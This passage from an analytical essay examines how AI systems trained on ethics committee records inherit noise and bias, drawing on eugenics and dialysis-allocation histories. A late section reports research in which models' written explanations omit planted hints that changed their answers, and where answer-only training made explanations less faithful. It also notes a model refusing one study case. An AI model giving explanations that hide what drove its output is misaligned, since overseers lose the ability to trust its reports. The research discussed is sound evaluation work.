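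They also prove that a single source can be enough, provided it makes its mistakes at random. So a system trained on one committee's files could in principle make fewer mistakes than the committee. It would need enough similar cases to distinguish the committee's occasional mistakes from the rules it usually follows, and METHAD had only 69 cases of all types.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways a model could outperform its sources, one of which is by removing noise. They simulated experts who wrote about made-up people and places, and replaced a share of each expert's beliefs with random errors. Even when each expert knew only a fifth of the facts, a model trained on the writing of 100 experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly.

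The simulated experts' errors were scattered over many wrong answers, so the right answer could be the most common one even though most experts were wrong. This can't happen with yes-or-no decisions, because everyone who is wrong gives the same answer, so a mistake made by most committees always wins the vote. Abreu and colleagues add that people who aren't experts in a subject often share misconceptions about it, so their errors are rarely independent.

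A model can also outperform every one of its sources by learning different subjects from different sources, if each writes mostly about what it knows best, as a lawyer writes mostly about law. Something similar could happen when hospitals pool their committees' decisions. The committee at a children's hospital hears more disputes about consent in minors than other committees do, so it would supply most of the examples of such disputes. The system benefits if that committee also judges them better than others do, but hearing more cases doesn't make its judgments right.

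The last way is to combine knowledge that no single source has in full. If one expert knows which town a person was born in and another knows which country that town is in, a model trained on both may be able to name the country of birth. This works because the facts fit together in a fixed way.

### Pooling several committees

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest that a system could combine training data from many committees, so that no single committee's failings dominate. They think this would probably do better than any one clinician or committee, but that depends on what kind of mistakes the committees make.

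Suppose three committees judge each case independently, each is right 80 per cent of the time, and a system has learned to give the majority's answer. The majority is right if all three committees are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

So the system is right in 89.6 per cent of cases. If the committees always make the same mistakes, it is right in only 80 per cent, because the second and third votes add nothing. If each committee is right only 40 per cent of the time, voting makes things worse:

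0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352

The table below adds a situation between the first two, in which half of each committee's mistakes are shared with all the others and half are its own:

| Mistakes | One committee right | Majority of three right | Majority of five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| Half shared, half independent | 80% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| All shared | 80% | 80% | 80% |
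| Independent, but each committee usually wrong | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

In the second row, the committees are all wrong in the same 10 per cent of cases. Adding more committees brings the majority's accuracy closer to 90 per cent but never past it. Goldberg quotes a similar warning that Cronbach and Gleser gave in 1965. A model built from several judges corrects for their lapses and individual quirks, but if they all misjudge how much a piece of information matters, the model will reproduce the error.

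Real committees can easily make the same mistakes, because they work from the same guidance and many of the same textbooks, and may share a bias against certain patients or types of research. But they also make separate mistakes. Angell's three committees made 54 decisions, and no single set of answers could have matched more than 46 of them. If each application had one right outcome, at least 8 decisions, or 15 per cent, were wrong. A system that learned the majority's answers might have corrected some of those, but we can't tell from the votes whether the majority was right.

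Votes alone can't show whether committees are good or terrible. Two independent committees that are each right 80 per cent of the time agree on 68 per cent of cases, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two that are each right 20 per cent of the time also agree on 68 per cent. At either accuracy, a system that gives the majority answer of three such committees agrees with each of them on 84 per cent of cases. If the committees are right 80 per cent of the time, the system corrects a given committee's wrong ruling in 12.8 per cent of all cases and overturns a right one in 3.2 per cent, so it is 9.6 points more accurate than that committee. If they are right 20 per cent of the time, those two figures are reversed and the system is 9.6 points less accurate.

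A committee is unlikely to be wrong in four fifths of all its decisions, but being wrong that often is more plausible for one narrow type of case that most committees misunderstand. The agreement ceiling doesn't establish correctness either, because the verdict committees share may be wrong.

### From easy cases to hard ones

The other objection from Demaree-Cotton and colleagues is that METHAD's training cases have rather obvious answers, while committees most need help with difficult cases. A pattern that indicates lung cancer in one patient probably indicates it in the next, but a trade-off that is acceptable in an easy ethical case may not be acceptable in a hard one.

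In one example from Meier and colleagues, a ten-year-old with leukaemia is suffering badly from the side effects of chemotherapy. The parents want it stopped, but the treatment is very effective and the outlook is promising. Both METHAD and the ethicists recommended continuing. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues contrast easy cases with that of Charlie Gard, a British baby whose parents and doctors went to court in 2017 over an experimental treatment. They ask whether a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life would justify three months of painful intensive care.

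METHAD could process both cases, since both involve a child's suffering, a possible benefit and the probability of that benefit. But the ethical dispute is partly about whether the weights that suit the first child also suit the second, and even a hundred more cases like the leukaemia case couldn't settle that. Removing noise doesn't help much either, because if committees are split on a hard case whose considerations are finely balanced, the majority may be small and accidental. The chess models had an advantage because the rules of chess are the same in difficult positions as in easy ones.

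A high agreement rate can hide poor agreement on hard cases. In a hypothetical test of 100 cases, a system matches the committee on all 90 easy cases but on only 5 of the 10 hard ones. Its agreement rate is 95 per cent, although it does no better than a coin toss on the hard cases.

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues offer a possible defence of METHAD. Some hard cases may have no single right answer, but the system could still show that one set of weights leads to stopping treatment and another to continuing it. That seems a better use of the system than prediction, though an agreement rate wouldn't measure how well it did this.

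They also propose training a system on very large numbers of ordinary people's judgements about short, simple cases. They argue that people struggle to keep every relevant factor of a long case in mind, and that a system could combine the factors more thoroughly, much as Dawes found with grades and examination scores. This could remove a lot of noise, but it would also replace the committees' shared errors with the public's. The same identity would apply, with the public in the committee's place.

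### When five language models agree

A hospital could ask several language models instead of pooling committees, and trust an answer that most of the models give. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, October 2026) shows what such agreement does and doesn't establish. The researchers wrote 60 short medical ethics cases and asked five models to answer each one yes or no, three times. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3-8B, all of which now have successors. Claude refused to answer one case, which left 59 for the comparison.

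Across every pair of models and every case, the answers matched in 466 of 590 comparisons (79.0 per cent), with a kappa of 0.55. Mitsuyama and colleagues deliberately set no reference answers and state that their results don't establish whether any recommendation was ethically correct.

Their counts make it possible to work out how little the votes reveal:

| How the five models split | Cases | Most answers that could be right | Fewest answers that could be right |
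|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 32 | 160 | 0 |
| Four against one | 19 | 76 | 19 |
| Three against two | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Total | 59 | 260 of 295 (88%) | 35 of 295 (12%) |

The 79 per cent agreement is compatible with the models being right 88 per cent of the time on average, if the majority was always right, or 12 per cent of the time, if it was always wrong. The lower figure is hard to believe, but the reasons for rejecting it come from knowledge of the cases or the models rather than from the agreement rate. If each case has a right answer, the disagreements do show that at least 35 of the 295 answers were wrong.

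Llama-3-8B disagreed with the other four models in 13 of the 19 cases that split four to one, and in 12 of those 13 it answered "no" when the others answered "yes". These disagreements weren't random variation between runs, because Llama gave the same answer in all three runs of all 60 cases, while DeepSeek-R1 did so in only 51. They could reflect a crude tendency to answer "no", which would fit Llama's low overall rate of "yes" answers, 17 per cent compared with 39 to 44 per cent for the others. A majority vote would overrule Llama in all 13 cases. That would be an improvement if Llama was simply too cautious, but it would give the wrong answer wherever the other four had learned the same error from similar training text.

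Models can all give the same answer for different reasons. Mitsuyama and colleagues compared the models' reasons in 7 of the cases where all five answered "no", and in 2 of them the main justifications differed materially. The sample is far too small to estimate how often this happens.

The cases were also much simpler than a real consultation, with a median length of 18 words, and none of the three researchers who prepared them was a trained ethicist. Agreement was lowest on the nine research ethics cases, at 60 per cent (interval 47 to 76 per cent), but a majority vote among five models would still produce an answer to each one. Somebody would have to judge the 12 cases where Llama alone said "no" to find out whether it or the other four models had the better answer.

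## Bias in the record of past decisions

Some of the mistakes that committees share are biases, meaning they go in the same direction across many decisions, usually for or against a particular kind of patient or study. Bias follows a pattern, unlike noise such as a tired committee's occasional lapse. If members regularly doubt what patients from one part of town tell them, a system trained on their decisions can learn this pattern as it would any other rule.

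Bias can enter the record when people choose which cases the committee sees, which decisions to keep, and how to turn those decisions into data.

### Which cases reach the committee

A clinical ethics committee hears about a dispute only if someone refers it. Staff at a hypothetical hospital ask the committee for advice when a patient with a psychiatric history refuses treatment, but accept the same refusal from a retired doctor. Even if the committee judged every referred case fairly, a system trained on its files would have almost no examples of refusals by patients without a psychiatric history.

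A much worse example is the Eugenics Board of North Carolina, which worked rather like an ethics committee, though it was not one. Set up by the state in 1933, it ruled on petitions to sterilise people whom officials considered unfit to have children. Its five members were the attorney general, the heads of the state's welfare and health boards, and the chief medical officers of two state institutions. It kept records, held hearings and heard appeals. According to the Governor's Task Force's *Final Report to the Governor of the State of North Carolina* (2012), the state sterilised nearly 7,600 people between 1929 and 1974, in most cases without their consent. Women and girls made up 85 per cent of them, 40 per cent were not white, and the youngest were ten.

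Within those totals, the proportion of Black people rose sharply. According to figures from the historian Johanna Schoen, given in Kaelber's *Eugenics/Sexual Sterilizations in North Carolina*, Black people made up 23 per cent of those sterilised in the 1930s and 1940s but 64 per cent in 1964–66, when they were about a quarter of the population.

Part of the explanation is that the people making referrals changed. The board's early cases came mostly from state institutions, but the state later allowed social workers to file petitions. The share of sterilised people who lived outside institutions rose from 23 per cent in 1937–51 to 76 per cent in 1952–66. Officials also worried about the cost of welfare payments, which they increasingly associated with Black women. Nichols, in *Eugenics Board of North Carolina (1933–1977)*, describes a manual that the board circulated to welfare and medical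 officials in 1948 to encourage referrals.

Comparing the board's rulings could fail to reveal any of this. Suppose the board had approved 95 per cent of petitions against Black women and 95 per cent of those against white women (invented figures). The equal rates would look fair, but if officials filed most of their petitions against Black women, most of the women sterilised would still be Black.

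A system that accurately reproduced the board's decisions would have learned to approve what officials asked for. It would also have learned from their descriptions of the cases, because the official who presented a petition supplied the medical history. Appeals did little to correct the record, and a state official told the North Carolina Governor's Task Force that appeals were typically ineffective once a case was far along.

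### Which decisions get recorded

The board's files don't cover everyone the state sterilised. Nichols reports that social workers and judges approved many operations without consulting the board. When North Carolina created a compensation fund in 2013, many applicants could not get money because the board had no adequate record of their case. A system trained on the files would have no data on these decisions, which probably received the least scrutiny.

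Published casebooks are selective in a milder way. Meier and colleagues hoped that using them would limit regional and national influences on METHAD. But the sources they list include *A Casebook of Medical Ethics* and *The Cambridge Medical Ethics Workbook*, so a system built in Munich probably learned a good deal of American and British practice.

Meier and colleagues warn that builders must collect cases in a representative and inclusive way to keep a system from discriminating. They used 69 cases to test whether the method could work, and they say it would need hundreds more. But adding hundreds of cases from similar books would not make the collection representative. To check whether it was, a builder would have to compare it with a log of the disputes that arise in hospitals, including those that nobody sent to a committee.

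### Who sits on the committee

In 1961, a county medical society in Seattle appointed seven people to decide which patients with kidney failure would receive dialysis, a new treatment available to only a few. They were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. Alexander (1962) described their work in *Life* magazine. Doctors first screened out anyone they considered medically or psychiatrically unsuitable. The doctors also advised the committee to reject everyone over 45 and all children, and the committee then decided to consider only residents of Washington State.

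For the remaining candidates, the members drew up a list of factors to weigh, including age, sex, marital status, number of dependants, income, net worth, education, occupation and "future potential". They chose not to know the patients' names.

Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. Five candidates were competing for two places:

- The banker pointed out that a housewife from Walla Walla would have to move to Seattle and that her husband could not afford it.
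- The housewife on the committee thought a chemist and an accountant had the best education, if the aim was service to society.
- The labour leader knew from experience that an aircraft worker's employer would help him to return to work.
- The surgeon took a small businessman's church work as a sign of character and moral strength.

The committee chose the aircraft worker, who had six children, and the businessman, who had three.

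The committee made too few decisions for a program to learn much from them. But a program trained to reproduce a longer record of this kind would have learned to prefer people with jobs, families, a church and enough money to live near the hospital. The members don't seem to have been malicious, but they relied on what they knew, which depended on who they were. If none of them knew a candidate's employer, for example, nobody could have vouched for it.

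A hospital committee may also listen more readily to some members than to others whose views are equally valid, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*. If so, the label recorded as the committee's decision may be one senior doctor's opinion.

### What the coding leaves out

METHAD could not have made the Seattle committee's choice, because its builders left out the principle of justice. Meier and colleagues explain that theories of justice differ on what is fair. Utilitarians want resources to produce the most well-being overall, egalitarians want equal access, libertarians emphasise individual freedom, and communitarians care about the community's welfare.

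Health systems differ in the same way. Meier and colleagues contrast Britain's National Health Service, which weighs costs against benefits, with the traditional American view that people should arrange their own protection. Including justice in their pilot study would have meant choosing between such views, and they did not want the study to depend on political assumptions. They also think distributive justice matters little in most discussions of individual patients.

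These are fair reasons, but the omission still affects the advice. METHAD evaluates one patient at a time, so it could recommend dialysis for all five Seattle candidates, which would not help the committee choose among them.

Leaving out justice can also distort what the system learns from ordinary cases. For example, a committee might advise against intensive care for a patient with a small chance of benefit, mainly because another patient needs the bed. Because none of METHAD's twenty questions is about beds, the program may learn from this decision that a small chance of benefit doesn't justify treatment, and advise against treatment even when beds are free. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and Meier and colleagues list it among the dangers of their approach.

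Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, argue that METHAD leans towards intervention, partly because its scale has no neutral midpoint. That explanation seems weak, because a threshold of 0.5 divides the scale evenly and outputs of exactly 0.5, which count as approval, should be rare. They also blame the removal of fairness considerations. This is more plausible, because the needs of other patients are usually a reason not to treat, and ignoring them removes that reason from the system's calculation.

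The answers the form does ask for can also be biased. Meier and colleagues note that people who have never had a disability often underestimate the quality of life of those who do. If a doctor enters a low figure for a disabled patient's quality of life, keeping that patient alive appears less beneficial. METHAD's builders designed the form so that patients could help fill it in, which should reduce this bias in a hospital. But the patients in the casebooks could not correct what the coders entered about them.

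An experiment on heart failure shows how race can affect an apparently neutral entry in the record. In *Does Race Influence Decision Making for Advanced Heart Failure Therapies?* (2019), Breathett, Yee and colleagues studied how clinicians choose patients for treatments such as heart transplants. They randomly assigned 422 members of a national heart failure organisation to a hypothetical case about either a Black man or a white man, without telling them the study's purpose. Participants rated the factors that mattered to their decision, and 44 thought aloud in interviews. The cases came with photographs, according to Healio's *Race influences decision making for advanced HF therapies* (2019).

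Breathett and colleagues found that race had a modest effect on decisions about transplants, particularly in conversations. They warn that real selection meetings are also conversations. According to MDedge's later summary, the most influential factors were a patient's social history and adherence (how reliably the patient follows treatment). Clinicians saw the Black men as less trustworthy and less adherent, although the patients' social histories were identical. The clinicians also described decisions about these treatments as hierarchical rather than democratic.

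If clinicians in real meetings judge patients this way, a system that accurately reproduced their decisions would learn not to offer transplants to patients with poor expected adherence. That rule sounds reasonable and doesn't mention race, so inspecting it would not reveal the bias, which would be in the adherence ratings the system received.

### Norms and circumstances that have changed

Some past decisions are unacceptable by present standards. North Carolina continued its sterilisation programme long after most other states had abandoned theirs, and did not repeal its laws on involuntary eugenic sterilisation until 2003. If a system closely reproduced the decisions of the state's eugenics board, that would now be a reason to reject it.

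More often, a norm changes gradually. Doctors usually treat capacity as all or nothing, but Meier and colleagues cite a growing number of authors who want to take account of the preferences of patients who lack it. METHAD therefore offers two intermediate levels of capacity. But its casebooks go back to 1989, and the older solutions may give those preferences no weight. If the labels reflect that, the system will learn to disregard a patient's preferences even when the form records her as "marginally capable".

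Past decisions can become outdated when circumstances change, even if nobody's values do. In 1972, Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to patients with kidney failure, and Seattle no longer needed a committee to choose who received dialysis. A system trained on the committee's earlier decisions would still reject some patients, because those decisions were made when there were too few machines.

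### The option nobody tried

Using what happened to patients as the label, instead of what the committee decided, doesn't avoid these problems, because a record contains the consequences only of the option that people chose. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. For example, if a committee refuses a study, nobody learns what would have happened to the participants.

The Seattle record has the same gap, because the committee could not know how well the patients it refused would have done on dialysis. Its members did know that refusal meant death. A retired pastor who had served on the committee told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that a doctor had reassured him at the first meeting by explaining that the candidates would die within weeks without treatment. Both men chosen at the reconstructed meeting were alive when Alexander wrote, but that doesn't show the committee chose well,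 since the other three candidates might have done just as well.

It is risky to predict how much harm refused studies would have caused from the results of approved ones. If a committee approves 300 studies and refuses 100, and six of the approved studies (2 per cent) seriously harm someone, a system trained on those results might predict the same rate for the refused studies. But the committee may have refused them because it noticed dangers that the data don't include, so the true rate could be 2 per cent or 40 per cent.

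Differences between committees can provide some evidence about whether the stricter one's refusals are justified. Suppose a national office randomly assigns 100 applications to each of two committees. The strict committee approves 70 studies, and 2 turn out to be harmful. The lenient one approves 90, and 5 turn out to be harmful. If the lenient committee approves everything the strict one would, about 3 of its 20 extra approvals are harmful. That is 15 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent of the other 70, so the strict committee's caution about those 20 looks justified. But with so few harmful studies, the difference could easily be chance. The comparison also provides no evidence about the 10 applications that both committees would refuse.

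Even complete information about outcomes would not settle whether a decision was right. If the team transfused Mrs Genericson and she lived, her survival would not show that they were entitled to override her refusal.

### What fairness costs in agreement

A fair system has to disagree with a biased record. In an invented example, a committee decides 1,000 requests for a treatment, 500 each from patients in groups A and B. The two groups have the same mix of medical conditions and prospects. The committee refuses 150 patients in group A and 100 in group B.

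Suppose an ethics committee decided 1,000 cases and refused 150 patients in group A and fewer in group B. A system that copied every decision would agree with the committee in 100 per cent of cases and keep the gap in refusals. A system that refused 100 patients in each group would remove the gap, but it would have to approve at least 50 of the patients in group A whom the committee refused. Its agreement rate could therefore be no higher than 95 per cent.

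| System | Refused in group A | Refused in group B | Highest possible agreement | Gap in refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 150 | 100 | 100% | 10 points |
| Equal, at the lower rate | 100 | 100 | 95% | 0 |
| Equal, in between | 125 | 125 | 95% | 0 |
| Equal, at the higher rate | 150 | 150 | 95% | 0 |
| Harsher to group A | 200 | 100 | 95% | 20 points |

A tester who chose the system with the highest agreement would choose the perfect copy, which is biased. The system in the last row doubles the gap but can reach the same 95 per cent agreement as the systems that remove it, so a tester can't tell from a score of 95 per cent whether a system has corrected the bias or made it worse.

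Of the three systems with equal refusal rates, one approves 50 more patients than the committee did, and another refuses 50 more. The record doesn't show whether the committee was too hard on group A or too easy on group B, so it can't establish which system is right. Equal refusal rates also don't guarantee good decisions, since a system could refuse 100 people in each group and choose the wrong ones in both.

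### Three checks and their limits

The most direct way to check for bias is to compare groups. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, who work on kidney allocation, suggest comparing a Black patient's chance of getting a kidney with that of a white patient who is otherwise the same. A tester needs to know each patient's race to do this. The North Carolina Eugenics Board's published reports did not break down its cases by race, age and sex together, so the statistician who worked for the state's task force could produce those figures only by going back through the patient files by hand.

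The comparison also needs many cases. In the invented example, the refusal rates are 30 and 20 per cent, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 5 to 15 points. With the same rates but only 50 patients in each group, the interval would run from about 7 points in favour of group A to 27 points against it. METHAD's 69 cases were therefore far too few to reveal a bias of this size.

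Comparing only patients whose other features are equal can also hide bias. Suppose staff rated 150 patients in group A and 100 patients with similar histories in group B as unlikely to follow the treatment, and the committee refused exactly those patients. If the tester compares only patients with the same rating, the gap disappears, because in both groups the committee refused everyone with a bad rating and nobody with a good one. To find the bias, the tester would have to examine how staff produced the ratings. The heart failure experiment could do this because the researchers wrote the histories themselves and changed only the patient's race.

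Another check is to train the system on old cases and test it on newer ones. If agreement is much lower than on held-out cases from the same period as the training data, the committee's norms, the types of cases or the rules may have changed. One such rule change was when the HRA began to give unfavourable opinions to applicants who did not reply in time. This check can't detect a bias that stays the same throughout, because such a bias doesn't lower agreement on the newer cases.

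A builder also cannot assume that newer decisions are better. Black people made up a much larger share of those sterilised by North Carolina in the 1960s than in the 1930s. Retraining a system on the latest decisions would have made it reflect a programme that had become more unequal.

Builders can also remove protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race or sex that should not affect the decision. The system then can't use them directly, but other facts can act as proxies. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give the example of postcodes, which are correlated with race and wealth. They also point out that some patients may have joined a waiting list earlier because they had better doctors, so even time on the list may not be neutral. The Seattle committee similarly chose not to know candidates' names, but its members still saw their occupations, incomes and net worth.

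In the invented example, a system that saw only the staff's ratings, without the patients' group, would still refuse 150 patients in group A and 100 in group B. Deleting every proxy isn't practical, because many also contain information that the decision needs. For example, a patient's ability to keep to a treatment can affect whether a transplant succeeds. And if the builder deletes the protected attribute from the whole dataset, nobody can compare the groups afterwards. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg therefore recommend keeping the attribute to detect and correct bias, but withholding it from the part of the system that makes the judgement.

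### Does a copy at least expose the bias?

A defender of these systems could reply that bias is harder to see in people than in a model. A committee that hears a few cases a month may never notice that it refuses one group more often, because each refusal has its own plausible explanation. A model trained on ten years of decisions holds the pattern in one place. In a model like METHAD, somebody can look up the weight responsible and change it, which is easier than changing the habits of a dozen committee members. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg similarly write that bias is much harder to correct in people than in an AI.

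Much of this is true, but it supports studying the record, which a hospital can do without taking the copy's advice. A table of refusals by group would have revealed the gap in the invented example. The copy also can't expose bias in referrals that never reached the committee, and it may turn biased ratings into a rule about adherence that looks sensible. A doctor who asks it about one patient won't see a pattern. If many hospitals use the same copy, they will all apply one committee's bias, including hospitals whose own committees did not share it.

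Anyone who finds a pattern in the record still has to decide whether it is bias. A committee that approves dialysis more often for younger patients may be discriminating by age or responding to their better prospects. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg define a biased judgement as one that results from a cognitive bias or from a feature that should not affect it. The record shows which features affected decisions, but deciding which features should affect them requires some other basis.

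They look for it partly in surveys, though they acknowledge that surveys measure only what people think should count. The vast majority of their participants agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not influence who gets a kidney, but participants disagreed about whether the number of dependants should. Public opinion can be badly wrong. In North Carolina, a private organisation called the Human Betterment League helped build public support for eugenics.

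Judging by these survey results, most people would support a builder who deleted net worth from the Seattle committee's list. Deleting the number of children would be much more controversial, and the aircraft worker might have lost his place as a result.

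## Testing whether the reasons match

An agreement rate compares verdicts, but two deciders can reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* (Byrnes and Robinson, 2025) describes a case based on one that an author handled as a clinical ethicist. A 17-year-old who had been HIV positive since birth began refusing his antiretroviral drugs during a hospital stay for something minor. He clearly understood his illness. Both his refusal and the thought of forcing the drugs on him distressed the nurses.

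The ethicist agreed that it can be right to give a distressed patient a life-saving drug by force, especially if one dose is enough. But this patient would need his drugs twice a day, indefinitely, and they could help him in the long run only if he cooperated. That was a good reason to respect his refusal.

Suppose the nurses had asked a program instead, and it had also recommended respecting the refusal, but only because it weights a capable teenager's wishes more heavily than medical benefit. A tester would record agreement. Now suppose the same patient catches a dangerous infection that one injection would cure, and he refuses the injection too. The ethicist's reason no longer applies, so the ethicist might now recommend giving the injection, but the program would still recommend against it.

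The patient's family would also want to know why the staff had stopped the drugs. Using the ethicist's reasoning, the nurses could tell them that forcing two doses a day on the patient for years would not keep him well. With the program, the nurses could say only that autonomy had outweighed benefit. Byrnes and Robinson compare this to saying a football team won because it scored more points.

### Comparing reasons with the minutes

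If a system writes out its reasons, a tester can compare them with the reasons in the committee's minutes. Peer review at scientific conferences offers a parallel, because reviewers give each paper a score and also list its weaknesses. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, took 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The conference had accepted 100 of them as talks and 100 as posters, and had rejected the other 100. Three language models reviewed every paper on the same scale as the human reviewers, where 4 is just below the threshold for acceptance and 6 is just above it. These are the median scores:

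| Reviewer | Rejected papers | Posters | Talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (average for each paper) | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but none separated talks from posters. The human reviewers had an advantage in this comparison because the conference used their scores to make its decisions. A model can also score accepted papers higher and still disagree with many of the conference's verdicts. Gemini's median score for rejected papers was 6, so at least half of them got a score that, at face value, favours acceptance.

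Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez then used a program to group the criticisms into 14 themes. Missing comparisons with existing methods came up more often in the models' reviews, while computing costs came up more often in the human reviews. So models that broadly tracked the decisions still emphasized different problems. But the researchers pooled the criticisms from all 300 papers, so their results don't show how often a model and the human reviewers rejected the same paper for different reasons. The researchers also didn't measure how much the human reviewers' emphasis varied from one reviewer to another.

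A test on an ethics committee's files should compare the system's reasons with the committee's case by case. Mitsuyama and colleagues compared five models' reasons using a procedure that would suit this test. Two investigators independently read the reasons without knowing which model had written them, classified the main justifications as substantially shared, materially different or unclear, and resolved their disagreements by discussion.

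A tester can measure how well the reasons match by counting the ones that the system and the committee share. In a hypothetical case, a research ethics committee refuses a study because the consent form is unclear, the payment is too high and nobody has planned for unexpected medical findings. The system also refuses it, citing the consent form, the payment, data storage and insurance. It found two of the committee's three reasons, and two of its four reasons appear in the committee's minutes. The tester needs both figures because a system that listed twenty possible concerns about every study would find nearly all of the committee's reasons without identifying which ones mattered.

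Language models tend to mention many considerations. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, and checked whether each written answer discussed the principles favouring either option. On average, the answers covered 86 per cent of the relevant principles, with both sides counted equally. A tester who only checks whether the system mentioned the committee's principle will therefore find a match most of the time. Asking which consideration the system treated as decisive is a better test.

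The comparison also needs a human benchmark, since committees that reach the same verdict often record different reasons. The minutes may not reliably show why members decided as they did. Chandak and colleagues cite earlier research in which physicians' stated priorities diverged from their clinical decisions. A mismatch between a system's reasons and the minutes could therefore mean that the system works differently from the committee, or that the minutes leave out what decided the case.

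### Reading the weights or reading the explanation

METHAD doesn't output reasons, but as Meier points out, an ethicist can check its weights instead. If the weight from a competent patient's refusal to the recommendation were close to zero, the ethicist would know that METHAD was likely to make mistakes in cases involving refusals, even if the test cases included no refusals.

Byrnes and Robinson reply that visible weights still don't explain a recommendation. A nurse could see that the program gave autonomy more weight than benefit, but not why autonomy deserved more weight in this case. They add that even the programmers could not work out why the program had arrived at those weights.

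They are right about what the patient's family needs, but the last claim is too strong. Meier and colleagues found that METHAD undervalued refusals because its training cases contained too few of them. That explanation gives a cause rather than a moral justification, so it would not satisfy a family, but it was enough for the team to find the fault and repair it. A tester who wants to predict the system's next decision can learn a lot from its weights, even though they would be useless to the family.

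A language model can write an explanation that a family would understand, but the explanation may not describe what produced the answer. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the factors that caused the output, a definition that *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) takes from research on interpreting models. *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that reading a model's reasoning can reveal a bias only if the reasoning is faithful.

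A common way to test faithfulness is to plant a hint. In an invented example, a tester asks a model about 100 cases, then asks again after adding a line to each: "The head of surgery thinks the team should transfuse." In 30 cases, the answer changes from "do not transfuse" to "transfuse". If only 6 of those 30 explanations mention the head of surgery and the other 24 cite the duty to save life, then those 24 leave out what changed the answer.

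*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) summarises recent results from tests of this kind. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, acknowledged using a hint in only 1 to 20 per cent of cases. Young (2026) tested 12 models with openly available weights and found faithfulness rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Because the rates vary so widely, a hospital would have to test the particular model it planned to use.

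*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a hint doesn't necessarily make an explanation unfaithful. That seems fair, since an explanation can be incomplete but accurate about everything it includes. But an incomplete explanation is little help to a patient if it omits the factor that changed the decision.

Training can also make explanations worse. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 experiment in which training that rewarded only correct answers reduced the faithfulness of explanations by 10 to 14 points, while accuracy stayed the same. If builders reward a model only for matching a committee's verdicts, its explanations could likewise become less trustworthy while its agreement rate stays steady.

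### Why the best predictor may work differently

A tester might hope to avoid explanations altogether by building several systems on different principles and seeing which one best predicts the committee's decisions. Surely the winner is the one that reasons most like the committee? Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this kind of inference on a task where they could know the right answer. They used 20 image-recognition models and a large set of human judgements, in which people looked at three photographs and picked the odd one out. The experiment had three steps:

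1. They fitted each model to about 4.5 million human answers by adding an adjustable layer that reweights and mixes the model's features.
2. They used one of the fitted models to generate artificial answers, with about as much random variation as people show.
3. They fitted all 20 models to the artificial answers from scratch, and checked which one best predicted answers it had not seen.

They repeated this with each model as the source. The source should have won every time, because it had produced the answers. It won less than 20 per cent of the time with a few thousand training answers, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80 per cent of the time even with 4.2 million.

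Much of the problem came from the adjustable layer, which let each model fit the same answers and so hid the differences between the models. When Avitan and Golan restricted the adjustment, they could identify the source more reliably, but the models predicted real people less well. The percentages apply only to these models and photographs, not to ethics committees. But a committee's record has hundreds of cases at best, and a tester cannot include the members' actual thought processes among the systems being compared.

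Chandak and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty when they tried to infer priorities from decisions. In one of their dilemmas, doctors must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient against her will. Holding her supports beneficence and non-maleficence, while discharging her supports autonomy and justice. If a doctor chooses discharge, this case alone can't reveal whether autonomy or justice was the reason. The researchers therefore looked for the four weights that best fitted a decision-maker's choices across all 50 cases:

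log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄

Here p is how often the decision-maker chooses the first option, each w is the weight of one principle, and each d is the first option's score on that principle minus the second's. The researchers scored an option +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither.

Autonomy received 43.7 per cent of the total weight for a panel of 25 American physicians taken together, but only 6 to 13 per cent for four of the 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. The other eight models were no further from the panel's overall profile than most individual physicians were.

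However, the weights depended on how people had scored the options. When other physicians rescored the options, the principle with the most weight stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models, and the full ranking of principles stayed the same for only 2, even though the models' decisions had not changed. The order of the models by distance from the physicians changed less, so the method is more useful for comparing a system with a panel than for identifying which principle has the most weight in the system's decisions.

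Avitan and Golan suggest choosing test items on which the competing models disagree. To apply this to an ethics committee, a tester can change a fact in a case the committee has already decided, so that different reasons lead to different verdicts.

### Changing one fact at a time

In an invented case, a 45-year-old man with a bleeding ulcer needs surgery. He has full capacity and understands that he will probably die without a transfusion. He refuses blood because he is a Jehovah's Witness. The committee advises the team not to transfuse, because a competent adult has refused.

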